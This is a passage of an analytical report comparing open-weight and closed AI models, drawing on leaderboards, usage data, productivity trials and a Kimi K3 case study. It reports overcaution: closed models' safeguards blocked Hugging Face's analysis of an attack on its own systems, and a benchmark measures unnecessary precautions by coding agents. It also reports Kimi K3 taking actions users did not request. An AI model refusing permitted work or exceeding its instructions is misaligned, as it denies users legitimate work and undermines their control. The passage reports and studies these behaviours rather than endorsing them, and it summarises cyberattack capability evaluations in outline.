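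The usual size of the gain is less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on the simulation's assumption about how much the versions differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain disappears as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is more plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone, but 11 points would still be more than a quarter of November's difference.

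Private testing does not always favour closed models, as Meta's case shows, but unequal access to data is more likely to favour them. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4% of the data from Arena's votes, with about 20% each going to Google and OpenAI. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the 8.8% excludes open-weight models that are not fully open source. When these are included, the study's figure is 38.6%, close to Arena's.

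Developers can use such data to train models to suit Arena's voters. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge, so the experiment does not show that human votes would rise as much. It does show that a model can improve on Arena's kind of request without improving much elsewhere. If closed developers have used their extra data this way, Arena overstates their lead.

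Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which submits open-weight models to Arena, and Arena was defending its own ranking.

Arena has since changed its rules. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind its rankings. It also introduced a provisional label for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions at once, which stays until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release. Since September 2025, a similar label has applied to any model that its developer first tested anonymously. A developer that wants a score before release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. These rules make another Maverick episode less likely, but developers can still test several versions privately.

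### What votes add to fixed tests

Votes are useful because people keep asking new questions, which developers can't train their models on in advance. Voters can also judge things that have no single right answer, such as whether a letter strikes the right tone or an explanation suits a beginner. Many ordinary users care more about these qualities than about graduate-level science.

Developers can still train models to do well on the site, even though users constantly submit new requests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and topics that are popular there. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the best for everyday use, ranked much lower.

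In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for agents, based partly on what users do in longer sessions, such as downloading a file or correcting the model. GLM-5.2 entered in tenth place, ahead of every other open-weight model and close to Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning mode off, according to Arena (2026). That rank may have been too high. In September Arena changed one of the measures because it had given models credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, but none for avoiding the mistake. Arena said that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and that the old measure had not captured this advantage.

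### Turning votes into months

Arena ratings, like benchmark scores, can be converted into a lag in months. The best open-weight rating in mid-November 2026 was 1,487. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored about the same, and Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first closed model to score clearly higher. As of 22 November 2026, the backward-looking lag was therefore about 12 months if the closed model only had to be level, and 9.5 months if it had to be clearly better. If Muse Spark 1.2 counts as open-weight, the lag is 9.5 months either way.

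This lag is about three times the 93 days that Raschka found in early December, and it is surprisingly long given that the closed leader wins only 56% of the votes. The lag is long because the top closed rating has risen slowly, by 23 points between March and mid-November, or roughly 3 points a month.

The result is a poor estimate of the lag in ability. By the same method, Claude Fable 5.2 would be more than nine months behind the closed frontier, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored a point higher in February. Arena's difference in votes is easier to interpret than its lag. It suggests voters would prefer the best open-weight model's answer about 44% of the time on ordinary requests to the site.

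### What people use open-weight models for

Voting on Arena is free, but using a model normally costs money. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the largest public study of model use. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens of requests and answers that passed through OpenRouter. Open-weight models' share of these tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. The share of Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

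Much of this use had little to do with the hardest tasks. Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters, accounted for about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming for 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract roleplay partly because they often have weaker content filters. In that case, a model can gain market share by refusing fewer requests, even if it is no more capable.

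Closed models handled most of the programming tokens on OpenRouter, and Anthropic alone took more than 60% of programming spending for most of the period. Programmers can see fairly quickly whether code runs, so their choices are better evidence of a model's ability than overall market share is. Price still skews both measures, since spending favours expensive models and token counts favour cheap ones.

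Open-weight models' market share can be much smaller when measured by spending than by tokens. In the study, DeepSeek V3 cost about a fifth as much per token as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If open-weight models handled a third of all tokens at a fifth of the closed price, they would account for 9% of spending.

OpenRouter's data also cover only part of the market. They leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably makes the open-weight share look too high, and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which makes it look too low. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, so they may be more willing than most to try a new one.

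Volumes outside OpenRouter are much larger. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it would process the OpenRouter study's 100 trillion tokens in two and a half days. Cloutier and colleagues say Fireworks' volume was twice that of OpenAI's API at the end of March, but the figures are almost five months apart in a fast-growing market, and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT.

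The figure does show that businesses now use open-weight models on a very large scale. Cloutier and colleagues contrast GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 with R1, which they say nobody used for economically valuable work. That is an exaggeration, but a model can be used heavily without being used for much valuable work. DeepSeek's models were the most-used open-weight family in the OpenRouter study, with 14.4 trillion tokens, at a time when roleplay dominated open-weight use.

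### Price, control and habit

The effect of price on market share is hard to separate from the effect of ability. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and they conclude that demand depends little on price. But more capable models also tend to cost more, and their ability may raise use about as much as their price lowers it. Isolating the effect of price would require comparing equally capable models at different prices, or following one model through a price cut.

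The most capable models can get very little use. GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens and handled less than a thousandth of DeepSeek V3's volume. GPT-5 Pro had been out for less than two months when the study ended, which explains part of the difference, but the volumes don't show that DeepSeek V3 was the stronger model.

Not all open-weight models are cheap. Tunguz calculated that in July 2026 the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. In November, Arena listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same price per token as the top-rated closed model, Gemini 4 Carbon, so a buyer who chose Kimi over Gemini at that price must have had a reason other than price.

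Some buyers choose open-weight models for the control they offer. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines, so that confidential records never leave them. A company can train the model further on its own data, and no supplier can withdraw it. These advantages can make an open-weight model the better choice even when a closed model is clearly more capable. Other buyers avoid Chinese models or prefer a closed service with a support contract, whatever the scores.

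Habit slows changes in market share in both directions. In the OpenRouter study, about 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had found the first model that could do their job and then built their work around it. Such users may stay with a closed model long after an open-weight one has caught up.

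Companies that adopt open-weight models can be just as slow to switch. Interconnects (2026) argues that they typically look for a model good enough for one task and then keep it, because setting it up is expensive. But people who rely on coding agents will keep paying for the best model, since a small improvement can save them a lot of time. If so, open-weight and closed models can gain customers at the same time.

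### Growing use with an unchanged lag

Adoption can therefore grow even if open-weight models never get any closer to the frontier. Suppose a company has 100 kinds of work, ordered by difficulty. Closed models can do the easiest 48 and open-weight models the easiest 40, and both can do two more each month, so open-weight models lag by four months. A year later, closed models can do 72 and open-weight models 64, and the lag is still four months. But if the company uses an open-weight model whenever one is adequate, it would now use one for 64 kinds of work instead of 40.

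The record so far is consistent with this. Open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose strongly during 2025, and by August 2026 eight of its ten most-used models were open-weight. However, Epoch AI's two estimates of the average lag do not show that it shrank as use grew.

Market share can't be converted into a lag in months, and no particular share would show that open-weight models had caught up. They could reach 80% of tokens while still four months behind, or stay at 20% after catching up if customers were slow to switch.

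Records of individual decisions to switch models would be more useful. If a company replaces a closed model with an open-weight one and accepts no loss of quality, the open-weight model was good enough for that job by the day of the switch. The lag for that job is then at most the time between the release of the first closed model that could do it and the switch. With enough cases, one could estimate how soon open-weight models become adequate for particular kinds of work, which total token counts cannot show.

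## What experienced users report and how far to trust it

People who work with both kinds of model often say that closed models handle long, unfamiliar or poorly described tasks better than open-weight models with similar scores. SemiAnalysis staff preferred Claude Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3, and Interconnects reports that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak on tasks unlike those in their training. If these users are right, estimates based on benchmark scores understate the lag for much real work.

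### Lambert's account

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, gives one of the more detailed versions of this claim. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he calls himself one of the biggest advocates of open models but says he still pays for closed ones. He has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of open models, so his account is more credible than the same complaint from a closed developer.

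In April 2026 Lambert wrote that users can notice the lack of robustness, for example when a model works with a long context. The context is everything the model can consult at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files or test results. It fills up as an agent works, and a model that handles long contexts badly may overlook early instructions or repeat itself. The user then has to start a new session and explain the task again. Lambert says open models need such restarts more often than Claude or OpenAI's Codex.

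He also says open-weight models are very far behind on a few tests that differ from what developers usually train for, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on countless other tests. He thinks they are far closer to closed models than many people expected, and not a fundamentally different class of model.

Only part of this is new evidence, because WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 are already among the private tests on which Ihle's team found a lag of 8 to 10 months. The remarks about long contexts and restarts come from using the models, and they fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps of a simulated attack and then stalled. But Lambert doesn't say how many more restarts open models need, or whether he ran both kinds of model in the same harness.

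Lambert attributes the difference to the market for training environments, the practice tasks on which developers train agents. The leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, and the laboratories that follow them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a well-known test, and to struggle in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private. He suspects they focus slightly more on benchmarks than American laboratories do, but calls it naive to explain their scores by that alone.

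Closed models can also disappoint in use. Lambert's example is Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark scores, though he says hardly anyone was using it for agents.

In *Podcast #21* on 2 December (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Lambert estimated that Chinese open models were four to six months behind closed ones. He gets such figures by counting back along a benchmark index such as the ECI, much as Raschka does, so they can't independently confirm the benchmark estimates, however much he uses the models.

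### Users who find open models good enough

Other experienced users are content with open models for much of their work. In July 2026, Lambert and Florian Brand compared their experiences in *Open models recap*. Brand works at Prime Intellect, which helps customers adapt open models. He used GLM-5.2 for cleaning up code and other routine jobs, and judged it about as capable as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models. His employer's servers ran it very fast, so he found it more convenient than choosing a smaller closed model and adjusting the settings. He also found Kimi K3 usable for daily work, though it missed unusual cases that Codex caught. Lambert said people he met in San Francisco were using GLM-5.2 for part of their coding.

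An open model can also be more useful because it refuses less. Brand said that Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its own systems with GPT and Claude, but their safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face used GLM instead, although Brand considers it less capable. A benchmark of requests that every model accepts would not show this advantage.

Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Of those who answered, 54% used open-weight models, and more than nine in ten of these also used closed ones. The sponsors, two software companies and an investment firm, conclude that open models complement closed ones but do not yet replace them. The figures support this only weakly, because 81% of respondents used several models anyway.

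In the same survey, 47% named losing context mid-task as one of the main ways agents fail. The question covered all kinds of agents, so the forgetfulness Lambert describes is not unique to open models.

Satisfied and dissatisfied users may be doing different work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tested how much a better model matters in everyday programming by studying developers who lost access to one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5 on the site.

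Hua measured how often a proposed code change became part of the project within seven days. With access to Fable 5, this share rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. After five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, which had brought benchmark gains of 5 to 18 points, the share fell by 0.9 points, also not a significant difference.

Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do. However, the merge rate is a blunt measure. More than 90% of changes were merged even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95% were merged by the developer who submitted them, so a merge shows that the developer was content with the code, not that the code was good.

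Both models were closed, but the same reasoning applies to open-weight ones. As with votes on easy requests, a user's report that an open model works as well as the best closed one may show only that both models can do the user's work.

### What users notice and tests miss

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) points out that coding benchmarks mostly give an agent a well-specified task and no feedback. The study covered 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, who sent a median of ten messages per session. Such messages can contain corrections, changes of plan and details the user forgot to mention. If someone asks for a login page to be "less confusing", a good model works out what that probably means or asks a useful question. This skill saves the user many messages but hardly affects a score on well-specified tasks.

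Chen and colleagues asked users to rate the agent after each piece of work. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task. Both models ran in OpenHands, so a more polished harness can't explain the result. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and most people contributed a single session, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a model performs over weeks.

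Users can also notice mistakes that a model later repairs. In August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company investigated only when the complaints persisted. It found three infrastructure bugs. Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final result gives the same score to a model that makes no mistakes and to one that makes five and fixes them all, but the second model takes more of the user's time.

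Other faults appear only after hours of use. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and an executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

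Willison (2026) describes one of these changes, which was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark that runs each task without a break would not trigger this bug.

In both cases users detected a real problem that tests had missed, but they could not diagnose it. In 2026 the cause was not the model itself, and users' descriptions varied widely because each change affected different people at different times. Lambert reports that open models, too, are forgetful in long sessions. The symptom alone doesn't show whether the cause is the model's weights, the harness or the company hosting the model.

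### Feeling faster while working more slowly

The best-known evidence against trusting impressions is METR's trial of AI coding tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks from large, mature software projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their working time for every task and usually recorded their screens.

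The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting AI to shorten the tasks by 39% and machine-learning specialists by 38%.

The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they were wrong about how AI affected their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

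The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that people misjudge the difference between two models. If both models make work feel faster than it is by the same amount, the user will still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong when one model creates a stronger illusion of speed, for example because it answers more quickly or sounds more confident.

Tools have also improved since then. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before (95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without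 it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Developers in the second trial had some sense of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit, compared with 6% overall. Experienced users may therefore be better at identifying the tasks where AI helps than at estimating how much it helps.

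Experienced users' numerical claims remain doubtful. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

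### Would users recognise the models without their names?

If closed models are clearly more robust, people should be able to tell them from open ones without seeing their names, at least after long use. There is little direct evidence on whether they can. Arena's blind votes favour the leading closed model over Kimi K3 only slightly, but voters mostly judge short exchanges and don't have to say which model is which.

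*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different kind of recognition. Two experts read counselling transcripts and judged whether the therapist was a person or an AI. They were right 56% of the time, while always answering "AI" would have been right 67% of the time. They labelled 60% of the transcripts from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 as AI, compared with 57% of those from its closed Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% of those from human therapists. The open model was thus hardly easier to spot than the closed one, but nobody asked the experts to tell the two models apart.

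A model's name alone can change how people or other models judge a text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels moved overall preferences by up to 50 percentage points. The name "Claude" consistently raised a text's scores and "Gemini" lowered them. The judges in that study were AI models, but *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels saying only whether a person or an AI wrote a text bias people even more than they bias models. If model names affect people in a similar way, some of the robustness that users see in Claude comes from its reputation.

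### Which way the biases push

Several common biases make open models look worse than they are. Closed developers can design the model, the harness and the servers to work together, which Interconnects considers a large advantage, while open models have to work in many different settings. A user who puts an open model into a harness built for Claude may blame the model for problems caused by the poor fit between the two.

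Habits have a similar effect. After a year with Claude, a programmer knows how much detail it needs and which jobs not to give it, and that knowledge may not apply to a new model. It isn't clear how quickly people adapt. Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which could mean that practice matters little or that its benefits take longer to appear.

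Overloaded servers spoil many first impressions of open models. Brand found Kimi K3's service overloaded at launch and much slower than GPT. Lambert says some of the odd behaviour users reported in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 may have come from faults in the company's own service. Hosting can also help an open model later, as it did when Brand used GLM-5.2 on fast servers.

Excitement about novelty biases user reports in favour of the newest model. Lambert observes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller, and he usually finds these claims overblown. In July, Willison (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 could match closed models, while Platformer's *China has a new top model* warned that the hype might be getting ahead of reality.

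Closed models benefit from novelty too. In the three days after the release of Fable 5, the developers in Hua's study named it in 82% of their code changes. When access returned in July, they named it in 27%. Cost, usage limits or satisfaction with Opus 4.8 could also explain the fall, but in any case a model's use in its first few days may be weak evidence of its lasting use.

The way people divide their work tends to make weaker models look better than they are. In the Notion, Amplify and Vercel survey, 44% of respondents chose a model according to the type of task. An open model given mostly routine jobs will fail less often than a closed model given the hardest ones. Hua found a similar effect between two closed models. In a simple comparison, developers merged changes made with Opus 4.8 more often than changes made with the stronger Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points. When Hua compared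 only changes by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant.

Commercial and political motives can bias opinions in either direction. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) lists interests on all sides of the debate. The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their lead, whereas Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models, and Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. Artzi also works for Google DeepMind, which makes closed models.

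Someone's interests don't always predict their bias. A closed developer that wants customers benefits if people think the lag is long, but one that wants restrictions on open models may benefit if they think it is short. Brand says that people on each side pick the benchmarks that suit them, so the same new model appears to be at the frontier or a year behind. He admits to having done this himself.

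Striking accounts also spread more easily, and people whose model performed about as expected have little reason to write about it, so public reports probably exaggerate both successes and failures. Surveys and ratings reduce this problem but don't remove it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and OpenHands users sent more messages in the sessions they rated than in unrated ones.

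### How to turn impressions into evidence

A sound study would have the same people use an open-weight and a closed model for several weeks, in the same harness and without knowing which was which. Participants would list their tasks before a random draw assigned a model to each, so that they couldn't give the harder work to the model they trusted more. The software would record working time, restarts, corrections and whether the result was still in use a month later. Participants could also rate each session, which would show whether their impressions matched the records.

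The most careful blind ratings come from *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary precautions taken by coding agents. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 pieces of finished work, with the models' names hidden and the order random. Every piece had passed its tests, so the ratings reflect qualities that the tests didn't measure, such as how easy the code was to maintain and how many corrections it needed. But the developers didn't work with the agents, and each model ran in its own company's harness.

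| Study | What it compares | Tasks fixed beforehand | Names hidden | Outcome | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | AI tools and no AI | yes | no | working time, with screen recordings | February–June 2025 |
| *ParanoiaEval* | eight closed models | yes | yes | ratings of finished work | none |
| Hua | Claude Fable 5 and older Claude models | no | no | merged code changes | seven weeks |

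*Copilot Arena* (2025) shows that researchers can also collect preferences from developers as they do real work in their usual editors. Smaller models did better on fixed benchmarks than in those preferences. This resembles the complaint about open models, but today's leading open-weight models are very large, so the result may not apply to them.

Hiding a model's identity is harder over weeks than for a single answer, because users can come to recognise its speed and style. Researchers could equalise the speed and ask participants at the end which model they had used. If they guessed right only about half the time, the model's identity stayed hidden. Their guesses would also show whether experienced users can recognise a closed model.

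A shared harness may still suit one model better than another. To check, researchers could run each model both in the shared harness and in the one its developer recommends. If an open model fell behind only when each model ran in its recommended harness, the product around it would be weaker, but its weights might not be.

Such a study would need many more tasks than METR's first trial, because two good models probably differ less than AI and no AI. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks:

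tasks needed ≈ tasks in the earlier trial × (earlier margin ÷ desired margin)²

METR's first estimate, based on 246 tasks, had a margin of error of about 18.5 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 3,400 tasks (246 × (18.5 ÷ 5)²). At two hours per task and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, paying participants would cost about $1 million. One difficulty in METR's second trial would be smaller here, since nobody would have to work without AI.

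To give the result in months, the study would also have to include older closed models. Suppose people using a new open-weight model did as well as those using a closed model from six months earlier, but worse than those using one from three months earlier. The lag in real use would then be between three and six months.

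## Kimi K3 judged by every kind of evidence

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had then been out for five weeks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one. Testers, voters and experienced users all judged K3 within days. Their verdicts ranged from best in the world at building web pages to about eight months behind in its underlying training. K3's lag is 11 days shorter if measured to the launch rather than to 27 July.

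### Results at launch

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, compares the model with five others. On the 33 tests of reasoning, coding and agent work that have scores for both models, Fable 5 won 20 and K3 won 13. K3 did far better against Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, and beat it on 33 of 35 tests. A selection:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
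|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 28.3 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 27.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
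| τ³-Banking | 33.4 | 26.8 | 33.0 | 27.6 |

According to the footnotes, Fable 5's safeguards triggered a fallback to a less capable model on 35% of SWE-Marathon tasks and 40% of Agents' Last Exam tasks, which weakens K3's wins over it on both benchmarks. Fable 5's scores there are a fair guide to what a customer gets, but they understate the model's ability. Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort throughout, and many tests ran different models in different harnesses.

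Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall. As handyai points out in *Model Drop*, the company also conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" in its launch post.

K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, third behind Fable 5 and Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) calls this comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so this index implies a lag of about 2.8 months.

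A preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gave a longer lag. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were 5.3 and 3.0 months old at its launch. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on the same day as Opus 4.6, scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 in Epoch AI's later table. A closed model had therefore passed K3's score at least 5.3 months before K3's launch, a lag nearly twice the figure from the Artificial Analysis index.

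K3 also ranked first on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives K3 a rating of 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. By Arena's rating formula, K3 would win about 57% of votes against Fable 5.

In August, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that K3 might score higher than Fable 5 on their average of four agent tests, although SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable 5 for daily work. Their averaging method may help explain this. They set the best result on each test to 100 and scale the others proportionally. On one of the tests, τ³-Banking, Moonshot's table lists K3 at 33.4 and Fable 5 at 26.8. If K3's score is the best, Fable 5 gets only 80 on that test, which lowers its average by five points. K3's lead of 6.6 percentage points on this one hard test could therefore outweigh small deficits on the other three.

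### Advanced mathematics and cyberattacks

K3 did much worse on some of the hardest tests. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI measured K3 at about 39% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. Those models' odds of solving a problem were about 14 times K3's. OpenAI's access to most FrontierMath problems can't explain why Anthropic's models also do so well.

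The most thorough outside assessment of K3, conducted jointly by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), covered cyberattacks. K3 scored well below the leading closed models on both tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never reached the final stage, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41. K3 still scored 32% overall for partial progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

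The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the other nine ended at about step 15 on average. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

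These results are preliminary. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3 before the weights came out, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards. That was the right choice for comparing ability, but customers using the public versions would run into refusals that K3's users would not.

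Smaller security tests gave mixed results. On a private benchmark called DeepSec, K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5, but a security tester who posts as s1r1us found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of their own tests. Neither result changes the joint assessment's overall finding that K3 was better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model but far behind the frontier.

### How far behind experienced users put it

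Lambert gave the shortest estimate. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he argued that the lag had fallen from a disputed six to nine months to roughly three to five. He cited K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index, its first place on Arena's front-end board and its second place on an index from the testing firm Vals AI. He thought DeepSeek's R1 had succeeded because DeepSeek switched to reasoning models very quickly, whereas K3 succeeded because Moonshot improved every part of building a model, including data, algorithms and practice tasks. Moonshot says K3's new methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. Lambert's account of these broad improvements is a good reason to expect Moonshot to keep up, but his estimate of the lag comes from rankings and shares their weaknesses.

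Mowshowitz estimated the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because it ran at maximum effort and partly because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs. He noted that K3 was clearly behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, and took this as proof that the gap was at least three months. He thought K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

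The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to judge K3's pretraining separately. According to Mowshowitz, he looked at how well K3 does mathematics in a single pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning first, which removes much of what post-training adds. He placed K3's pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The midpoint between those models' release dates was almost eleven months before K3's launch, but Greenblatt allowed for some other advantages and estimated a lag of about eight months. This is compatible with Lambert's estimate of three to five months, because good post-training can make up for a weaker base model on many tasks.

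Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, likened K3's performance in coding sessions to that of the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which were 3.5 to 6.5 months old when K3 came out. Ball's employer competes with Moonshot and benefits if customers think open models are far behind. But he also said that distillation could not explain K3's performance, which does not help OpenAI's case. Some of his colleagues rated K3 more highly. One, who posts as roon, said it was at least level with the public frontier but predicted that people would find it somewhat less useful in practice than its scores suggested.

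In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) describes one working session. He kept Anthropic's harness and his usual settings and changed only the model. K3 felt slow at first, but within an hour he had forgotten which model he was using. He still preferred Opus for difficult work because it was better at handling ambiguity and stopping at the right point, and less likely to do things he hadn't asked for. Moonshot lists excessive initiative among K3's limitations, so his complaint about unrequested actions probably reflects the model and not just one user's habits.

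The session cost $7.18. Dubach calculated that the same traffic would have cost $11.96 with Opus 4.8, but that assumes Opus would have used as many tokens. On the office-work test AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more per task than Opus 4.8. A single session, with no comparison run and with the model's name visible, can't establish that K3 lags or that it saves money.

Other users disagreed, and their opinions seem to depend on the work. Mowshowitz quotes one who thought K3 was the first Chinese or open model to deserve its benchmark ranking, for everything from coding to writing. Another gave three models a hard machine-learning design problem. K3's design was complicated and did not work, GPT-5.6 Pro's was complicated but workable, and Fable 5's was simpler and worked. A third found K3's results on two coding tasks acceptable but seriously deficient compared with Fable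 5's.

### From first place on Arena to an erased lead

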